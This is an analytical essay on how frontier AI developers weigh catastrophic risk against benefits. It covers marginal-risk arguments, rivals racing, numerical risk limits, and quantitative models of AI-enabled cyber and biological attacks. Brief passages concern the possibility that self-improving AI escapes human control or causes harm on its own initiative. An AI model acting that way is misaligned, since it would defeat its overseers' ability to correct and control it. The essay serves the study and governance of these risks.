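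About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile, on a simple count of lives, if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and thinks an extra year of safety research would cut it by a tenth, to 9%, should therefore want to wait. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In a later paper, Jones estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without placing any value on future generations.

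### If a rival would release anyway

The argument from marginal risk can justify a release even when both the risk limit and the balance of benefits against risks would forbid it. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise in its current policy, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

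Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer stays in the race, and 12% if it leaves and its rivals keep their pace. The developer should then stay. But its progress may push rivals to move faster. If leaving slowed everyone down by a year, and that year cut the risk by a quarter, the chance would fall from 12% to 9% and leaving would be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require the company to estimate this effect.

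The policy attaches conditions to the argument. Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small, and publish extra analysis, including a comparison with its competitors. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission, have to approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. However, the policy sets no level of total risk at which the argument can no longer be used.

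Anthropic also made promises that depend on what its competitors do. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
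| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

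The collective-action argument describes the last situation, in which Anthropic has left itself free to decide. Anthropic is no longer bound by the first promise if a competitor catches up, or by the second if even one competitor is careless.

A narrower clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may change these terms.

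OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's in one respect. It applies only after a rival has released a model, which an outsider could check, while Anthropic can also cite what it expects rivals to do. But if every company adopted OpenAI's clause, each would need safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company. Google's framework doesn't require even that slight improvement, since it lets Google accept a risk if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

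### Five developers, each adding almost nothing

Marginal risks add up across developers as well as over successive releases. If five developers with similar models each add a separate risk of 0.4% a year, each stays under a marginal limit of 0.5%, but their combined risk is about 2% a year.

The problem is worse if the risks overlap. Suppose terrorists need only one capable model, and any one of the five developers' models would raise the yearly chance of an attack from zero to 2%. If four developers release their models, the fifth adds almost no risk, because terrorists who can't use its model will use another. Each of the five can truthfully make this argument. The world then faces a 2% yearly risk that appears in no developer's marginal analysis, even though the five could have avoided it by all holding back.

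A limit on absolute risk would stop all five developers if they all followed it. But if only one does, it loses revenue and influence while the risk stays at 2%. Anthropic's argument is therefore correct for a single developer in this example, but disastrous if all five rely on it.

The usual remedy is a conditional promise, in which each developer agrees to stop if the others do. Anthropic's second commitment has roughly this form, but it works only if companies can check what their rivals are doing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, partly to make such promises verifiable. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He said this would in some cases need government support for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*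 also calls for collective action by the companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives.

A government could also set a risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers, much as aviation regulators divided their accident budget among possible failures. Under a total limit of 0.5%, for example, five developers would get 0.1% each. This works when the risks are separate, because each developer then controls its own share. When the risks overlap, the regulator has to judge every model by its absolute risk instead.

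### The critics and the companies' replies

On 18 November 2026, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion. The coalition mainly accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, despite the company's own warnings that humans could lose control of such AI or that it could put too much power in a few hands. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI companies to move faster.

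Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also accused Anthropic of promoting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its promises to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's policy confirms the charge about pausing. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic published the change and its reasons. Some of the signatories also run AI companies.

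Nate Soares, who signed the statement, asked more directly in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions of dollars makes a difference. He wasn't confident of the answer, but he argued that a company that takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything it can to change the circumstances that force the choice.

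Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, defends the strategy as a "Race to the Top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become more interested in it. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

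He still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as competition allowed. He thinks domestic measures probably couldn't make the risk very small, because that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

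The length of a company's lead matters for the same reason, because a careful developer without a lead has no extra time to work on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a writer who posts as CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use this way, but accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This suggests that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about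 whether one could sustain a year-long delay.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that human empowerment is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Benefits might not override such a limit, but its effect would depend on where OpenAI set it and who could change it.

### Which of these disputes can disclosure settle?

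Developers could resolve part of the argument about rivals by publishing their assumptions. A company that relies on marginal risk could state which competitors it expects to release a similar model, when, and with what safeguards. If it predicts a rival release within three months and none comes for a year, outsiders can see that it overstated the pressure and discount its next prediction. They still couldn't observe what would have happened if the company had paused, since its own release may have led the rival to release sooner.

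Publication would also show whether a company had counted benefits and risks in the same way. For the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, the expected harm was $5 million in absolute terms but $1 million in marginal terms, against a benefit of $40 million. If rivals' models would cause four fifths of the harm anyway, they might also provide four fifths of the benefit, leaving a marginal benefit of $8 million.

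| Comparison | Benefit | Expected harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both absolute | $40m | $5m | 8 to 1 |
| Both marginal | $8m | $1m | 8 to 1 |
| Absolute benefit, marginal harm | $40m | $1m | 40 to 1 |

The last row makes the release look five times better than it is. An outsider could find this mistake only if the company stated the baseline for both figures. The company should also disclose who receives the benefits, and whether it has counted its own revenue or the value of keeping its lead. Medical device makers are not allowed to weigh business advantages against a risk, but an AI developer could argue that its commercial success benefits the world by paying for safety research.

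A company can disclose its choice of γ and the weight it gives to future generations, but more evidence about AI won't show whether those choices are right. It also won't settle what consent a developer needs from the people at risk. If every one of them had to agree, a single refusal could block any technology. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. On that view, a developer would have to show that the people who bear the risk share fairly in the gains, and people would still disagree about what is fair.

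Governments could consent to the risk on behalf of their citizens, as they do for nuclear power, but the American government can't consent for people elsewhere, and future generations have no government to represent them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that the man proposing the plan runs the company that is winning the race. Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, signed the November statement. If Anthropic published a precise estimate of the risk, Nepal's government could dispute the figure but could not refuse the risk.

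## Can AI developers set a numerical limit on risk?

A developer can easily publish a numerical limit on risk, but showing that a model stays within it is much harder because no test directly measures the chance of a catastrophe. The main proposals therefore translate the limit into things a developer can measure, such as a model's test scores or the share of attacks its safeguards stop. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reported that no AI developer had stated an explicit risk tolerance as of early 2025. xAI and Meta have since published numerical limits, but these apply to how a model behaves rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

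### What the limit has to cover

A limit such as "no more than a 0.01% chance of disaster a year" means little until someone defines a disaster. Koessler and colleagues want whoever sets the limit to settle its scope first, including where the harm happens and how directly the model causes it. They suggest that the limit may have to cover the whole world, since companies offer their models globally. It could still leave out indirect effects, so that an attack by someone using the model would count but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. This partly answers the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to be responsible for every consequence.

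How strict a limit is also depends on how many risks it covers. American regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the debris, toxic gas and blast risks from rocket launches. In 2016 they switched to a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total allowed risk about the same. If an AI developer instead applied a 0.01% annual limit separately to each of eight kinds of catastrophe, it could accept a total risk of about 0.08% a year without exceeding any of the limits.

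Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from another industry or country, but these precedents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Two AI developers could therefore choose limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 and both cite a precedent.

### From the limit to the safeguards

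The framework by Campos and colleagues comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It links a risk tolerance to two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's score on a test of some ability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example how often users get around them. For each level of danger, the developer works out the minimum level of control that keeps the risk within its tolerance. If the developer can't achieve that level, it must pause development.

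In the framework's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The score is only useful if its connection to real attacks is known. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by 10 percentage points, then using those tasks as the test. They acknowledge that connections between test results and real attacks are still hard to establish.

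The following chain is invented, but it shows the arithmetic. A developer sets a limit of 0.01% a year on the chance that its model enables a mass-casualty attack, meaning one that kills about 1,000 people. It estimates that groups around the world make 20 serious attempts a year, and that unrestricted help from the model would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add

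20 × 0.09% = 1.8% a year.

This is 180 times the limit, so the safeguards can let through at most 1 attempt in 180. In general,

share to stop = 1 − limit ÷ (attempts × added chance per attempt).

Here the result is about 99.4%. "Stopping" an attempt means denying the group the model's help. The group might carry on without it, but the limit covers only the risk that the model adds.

| Attempts a year | Added chance of success per attempt | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts to stop |
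|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 points | 1.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.09 points | 0.18% | 94.4% |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 6% | 99.8% |

The second row has the same model and limit, but only two attempts a year. Reducing the estimate from 20 attempts to two relaxes the safeguards as much as making the limit ten times looser, and testing the model can't show which estimate is right. Intelligence agencies know more than AI companies about how many people are attempting such attacks, while the companies know more about their models. A regulator could therefore supply the number of attempts, which would also stop companies from choosing a convenient one.

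The third row allows for uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer could compare the upper end of its estimate, not just the average, with the threshold. If the added chance per attempt is probably 0.09 points but could plausibly be 0.3, the developer would have to plan for 0.3.

A higher requirement is also harder to verify. Even if the safeguards stopped every attack that testers simulated, the developer would need about 53 simulated attacks to be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 94.4% of attempts, and about 540 to be equally confident of 99.4%. Real attackers might still find a trick that none of the testers tried.

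The developer can also work in the other direction, from safeguards to a capability threshold. If its best safeguards stop only 95% of attempts, one of the 20 attempts each year gets the model's help. The 0.01% limit then allows the model to add at most 0.01 percentage points to that attempt's chance of success. This increase is the capability threshold, and a model that exceeds it is too dangerous to release with those safeguards. Campos and colleagues expect developers to work mostly in this direction, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and a developer often has to take their strength as given.

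The chain fits loss of control less well, because there are no attempts by outsiders to count. Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm on its own initiative won't do so. One possible measure is the share of the model's internal workings that researchers can explain. But Campos and colleagues noted in 2025 that no method yet gave strong assurance for large language models. Nobody has shown how to convert such a measure into a yearly probability of disaster, either.

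### Where benefits could enter

Koessler and colleagues think any risk limit should take benefits into account. Shipping regulators have done this by using company revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it accepts, then applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it misses much of the value of scientific discoveries and would let a company justify a higher risk by selling more.

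In the invented chain, benefits would have to be very large to make much difference to the share of attempts the safeguards must stop. If a regulator doubled the limit to 0.02% because of the model's benefits, the safeguards would still have to stop 98.9% of attempts.

Benefits could also count when risk falls in a band below the limit, as under Britain's ALARP rule. Suppose a model has an annual risk of exactly 0.01% of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and another safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, which is worth $500,000 at $10 million per death. If the developer had to accept costs of up to ten times the benefit, it could refuse the safeguard only if it cost more than $5 million a year, an amount a leading AI company could easily afford. Lost usefulness might matter more than the expense, for instance if the safeguard also blocked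 vaccine researchers. The rule would have to specify whether a developer may count that loss.

Campos and colleagues treat the risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among a model's abilities, partly according to the benefits it expects from each. If the developer in the example gave half its budget to cyber risks because coding is so useful, the limit for mass-casualty attacks would fall to 0.005%. Safeguards against those attacks would then have to stop 99.7% of attempts. Benefits would affect which risks the developer takes without increasing the total risk, and an outsider could check how it divided the budget.

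Raman and colleagues say no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against risks below that level. Their examples of fully worked-out thresholds use "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers, so someone still has to decide where intolerable risk begins, and could consider benefits when doing so.

Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might discover that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, but keep the threshold because the capability is so beneficial. This follows from their view that risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions. But it would let a company exceed its risk limit because of the benefits, and outsiders wouldn't know unless the company published the exception.

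### Who should set the number?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds for AI. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average response was −1.43 for companies alone, −0.42 for governments alone and 1.08 for panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and people affected by AI. The experts agreed more strongly, at 1.54, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and Schuett had already argued for risk thresholds in a paper with Koessler.

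Koessler et al. and Campos et al. would have regulators set the limit, because regulators have more legitimacy than developers to decide what risk the public should bear. Government agencies commonly set such limits in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Until regulators do so for AI, Campos et al. want developers to consult the public, set their own limits, and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries.

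Regulators are often slow, though, and a national regulator can't easily set a limit for the world. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic for a poorer one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) considers the related question of who should decide how much access different users get to powerful models. It favors leaving this to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, while an international standards body publishes the criteria and the evidence required.

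A standards body would be well suited to defining what counts as a mass-casualty event or how to test safeguards. It has less authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and existing standards mostly avoid doing so. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risks, lets organisations choose their own criteria, as ISO 14971 largely does for makers of medical devices. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, each with responses fixed in advance. Governments could decide how much harm belongs in each category, and a standards body could write the responses.

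The public might choose a much stricter limit than companies or economists would. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that he helped to run. Half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Under the simple assumptions of Jones's model in the previous section, the 20 extra years alone would justify a one-off extinction risk of about 8%. Four in five Australians would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

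These answers are evidence that many people want great caution, but they don't provide a limit. Someone who prefers 0.5% to 5% may still consider 0.5% far too high. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so a regulator would have to choose one before turning this expectation into a number. People also answer hypothetical questions differently when the wording changes, and one survey in one country can't show what people elsewhere would accept.

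The experts in Schuett's survey were less keen on consulting the public than on consulting researchers or civil society, and some worried that most people lack the technical knowledge. That concern is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an attack is, but a weaker reason not to ask how much risk they are willing to bear.

### False precision

Critics worry that a numerical limit will produce numbers that look scientific but aren't. The forum post *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, which favours very cautious standards for AI, argues against rules that call for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

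Koessler and colleagues reply that a numerical limit should inform a decision without determining it. The surveyed experts were evenly balanced on a strict rule against deploying a model that exceeds a risk limit (an average of 0), but they strongly supported further scrutiny of such a model (1.49). Using limits this way is reasonable while risk estimates are so poor. But if exceeding a limit only triggers further review, a company can complete the review and release the model anyway. A stronger version would require the company to notify a regulator with the power to block the release.

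Raman and colleagues answer the same worry with "good, not perfect" thresholds and a wide margin of safety. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest setting the threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A margin helps if the estimate is somewhat wrong, but not if it is wrong by a factor of 1,000. How often errors that large occur depends on the quality of real estimates, which the next section covers.

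### Limits chosen to fit a release

A company that already knows its new model carries a 0.03% risk could announce a limit of 0.05%. Campos and colleagues would make this harder by moving most of the work to before the final training run, when the developer doesn't yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. At that stage, the developer can set its risk tolerance, model the risks and predict which safeguards it will need. If it later loosens the limit, outsiders can compare the two versions and ask why.

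Setting a limit to fit a risk that already exists can be honest. British ministers did this for Canvey Island, but a company that did it alone would be approving its own product.

### Publishing an accepted number of deaths

If a company limits the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 0.01% a year, it accepts up to 0.1 expected deaths a year from such attacks. Its lawyers might prefer not to publish anything that allows this calculation, because a victim's family could present the figure in court as proof that the company knew people might die and went ahead.

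Developers have some reason to worry about the legal risk of setting a numerical limit. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in one of its Pinto cars. The court cited evidence that Ford had balanced lives against profits when it put off cheap improvements. In a 2000 study by the economist Kip Viscusi, people eligible for jury service tended to punish a company more if it had calculated that a safety improvement wasn't worth its cost. SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework add to the risk.

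Secrecy gives limited protection, however, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. A company that never estimated the risk could also look negligent. The better solution is for a regulator to set the limit, so that the company follows a public rule instead of having to defend a number it chose. Compliance wouldn't always protect the company from being sued, but legislators could also give some protection to companies that publish honest estimates.

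### Are capability thresholds enough?

Many developers would say that capability thresholds already serve the purpose of a numerical limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe these thresholds as a proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on them for now.

Developers who use capability thresholds still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats one company's capability thresholds as implicit risk tolerances, and argues that the company should state its tolerance because it will operate with one anyway.

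Thresholds set without a common measure can also be inconsistent. A company might unknowingly accept a 1% yearly chance that cyberattacks kill 1,000 people, while spending heavily to reduce the yearly chance that biological weapons kill as many from 0.01% to 0.001%. Even rough estimates of both risks in the same units would show that the money could do more good elsewhere.

Industry may resist basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In Schuett's survey, private-sector respondents were neutral on the idea (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). A developer could keep its capability thresholds and publish each one with the number of attempts it expects and the share its safeguards stop. If the threshold were 0.01 percentage points and the developer expected 20 attempts a year, with safeguards stopping 95% of them, anyone could work out that it had accepted a risk of 0.01%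 a year.

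## Can the risks and benefits of a model be estimated well enough to compare?

A developer can publish how many attacks it expects and what share its safeguards will stop, but it needs a basis for those numbers. For cyberattacks, researchers have built detailed models that estimate expected losses from an AI system's test scores. For new biological weapons, the high end of Anthropic's latest estimate is 400 times the low end. Estimates of benefits are less developed than either, because companies mostly report what people did with a model and seldom report how much harm it prevented. Even so, some decisions would be the same under any plausible figures.

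### From a test score to a yearly loss

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose framework ties risk limits to test scores, has also developed a method for estimating the risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method, which should eventually cover all four risks that companies must assess under the EU's Code of Practice. The work starts with cyberattacks, where AI is already raising the risk and companies have experience quantifying it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, which Barrett and colleagues selected with four security experts.

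For each kind of attack, risk modelers first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, based on past attacks and intelligence about attackers. They then estimate how AI changes that risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, AI can change four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

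The invented example below has a similar structure to the scenario in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). That scenario starts with the attackers and their attempts, gives a probability for each of three steps, and ends with the economic damage. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the previous steps.

| | Without AI | With AI |
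|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of writing malware that works | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of getting it into the target's network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of avoiding detection until the damage is done | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2m | $2m |
| Expected damage a year | $20m | $72m |

AI more than triples the expected damage here, although no single input more than doubles.

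Figures like the 40% have to be estimated, so Barrett's team asked nine security experts for estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts worked from AI models' scores on two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. The team also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the language models' answers for implausible values.

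The team then turns each set of answers into a distribution, a curve that shows which values are more likely. A computer draws one value from each curve, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times. This process, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The range can be wide even if experts are unsure about only one step. If they put the chance of writing working malware between 25% and 60%, the expected damage in the example ranges from $45 million to $108 million. AI's contribution ranges from $25 million to $88 million, a more than threefold difference. These ranges don't include uncertainty about the number of groups or the damage they do.

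These models do well on the third of the five checks, since an outsider who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the result changes. Their accuracy is harder to judge. Nine experts are a small group, and language models with similar training may agree and still be wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete, and that an attack on one system can spread to others. The benchmarks will also become less informative as AI models approach full marks, because two with the same score could differ greatly in what they let an attacker do.

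Records of actual misuse could replace some of the guesses. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes attackers who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It tries to measure how much more harm they did than they would have without AI, looking at the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. If a company published enough of these cases, researchers could compare them with the experts' predictions.

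Barrett's team compares the risk with AI to the risk with almost no AI, so its models estimate how much risk AI as a whole adds. A developer that argues from marginal risk would need a second estimate, of how much risk its own model adds when attackers already have its rivals' models.

### Estimating an attack that has never happened

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so estimates of them depend more on judgement. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. The study considers a scenario in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. This might raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The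 study equates this increase to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

A reader can work out the assumptions behind these figures. The probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, so 12,000 expected deaths implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people. Dividing the dollar figure by the expected deaths gives roughly $8 million per death. Someone who thinks such an epidemic would kill a tenth as many people on average can replace the 12,000 with 1,200.

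Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a different danger, in which a well-resourced group develops a new weapon far worse than COVID-19. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the probabilities in the first three rows of this table and the totals in the last. He asks how many groups, or "threat actors", there are but doesn't give a number. The product matches his totals if there are ten.

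| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Total for ten actors, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The fit is exact, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic assumed ten actors. The number of actors matters as much as the probabilities do. If there could be five to twenty actors, the total runs from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 25, which is a 1,600-fold range instead of a 400-fold one.

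A range this wide can't show whether a developer is within a limit that falls inside it. The hypothetical limit in the previous section, 0.01% a year, is about 1 in 1,000 per decade. The low total is a twentieth of that limit, and the high total is 20 times the limit. The estimate also covers the whole danger, so Anthropic would still have to work out how much of it a particular model adds before comparing that amount with the limit.

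It's unlikely that all three probabilities are at the bottom of their ranges, or all at the top. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total narrows to roughly 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170, which still includes the limit. But the errors may not be independent. Mowshowitz argues that groups are much more likely to make an attempt if they expect it to succeed, so if either the probability of an attempt or the probability of success is too low, the other probably is too.

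He also writes that Anthropic thinks the first step is probably already happening. With ten actors, a 10% chance for each gives a 65% chance that at least one makes an attempt, while a 1% chance for each gives only about 10%. So if Anthropic does think someone is probably trying, 1% is too low. Fixing that input at 10% raises the low total to 1 in 2,000 and narrows the range to 40-fold, a large improvement from one piece of information. An outsider can make this correction only because Anthropic separated the steps.

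Mowshowitz thinks even the high total is too low. He thinks the figures for use are much too small, especially for accidental release, and he distrusts any argument that multiplies several unlikely-sounding steps to reach a reassuring answer.

The high end of the range matters most when comparing risks with benefits, because it largely determines the average. If the low and high totals were equally likely, the average would be about 1% per decade, half the high total and 200 times the low one. Anthropic suggested that if a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 had a 1% chance each year, the expected damage could be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. At a lower figure of $100 billion per percentage point of annual risk, Anthropic's range comes to $50 million to $20 billion a year. Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times worse than COVID-19, and ten times the damage would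 raise the range to $500 million to $200 billion a year.

### Better off than what?

To estimate the benefit of releasing a model, a developer has to say what would happen without the release. The hypothetical model that finds software flaws would save software owners $40 million a year compared with having no such model, and its expected harm is $5 million. If a rival will release an equally good model in three months, the benefit of this release is only three months of savings, or $10 million.

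The alternative to releasing a model now is often to release it a little later, and a developer can compare those two options without estimating everything the model will ever do for the world. At $35 million a year in net benefit, two months of extra testing would cost the public about $5.8 million. Suppose the testing would cut the yearly risk of a $1 billion attack from 0.5% to 0.3%, and people will use the model for two years. The expected saving is $4 million, so the developer should release now. If testing would cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected saving is $8 million and the developer should wait.

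Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A model that finds software flaws may do most of its good in the first year or two, when there are many old flaws to find, while attackers can keep using the same ability on new software. A benefit estimate for the first year would then be too high for later years.

The total also doesn't show who gains. Large companies with security teams can fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Small hospitals that install updates late may get little of the $40 million and face most of the attacks.

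The unit of measurement is another problem. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives examples from many fields. In one, staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office now use Claude to produce their report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. This example at least has a baseline, but it measures time saved on a report rather than lives saved. Someone would have to find out whether health workers reached patients sooner as a result.

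Anthropic has occasionally stated a benefit in money. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme to help organisations use its models to find and fix security flaws, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. How much of that sum to credit to the model depends on whether the bank would have caught the fraud or recovered the money anyway.

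### From 33,000 flaws to harm averted

Security is one of the easier benefits to measure, because flaws are discrete and people record what happens to them. According to the *Public Benefit Report*, defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". Estimating the harm averted requires knowing how many of these flaws are real, serious and new, how many were fixed, and how many would otherwise have been exploited.

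Anthropic also runs a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It counts flaws of all severities, but only in open-source projects, so it isn't a breakdown of the 33,000. It does show what can happen between finding a flaw and fixing it. These are the dashboard's figures for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
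| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That rate shouldn't be applied to all 37,966 findings, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones rather than choosing at random. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an example of what can happen to such reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from a new Anthropic scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

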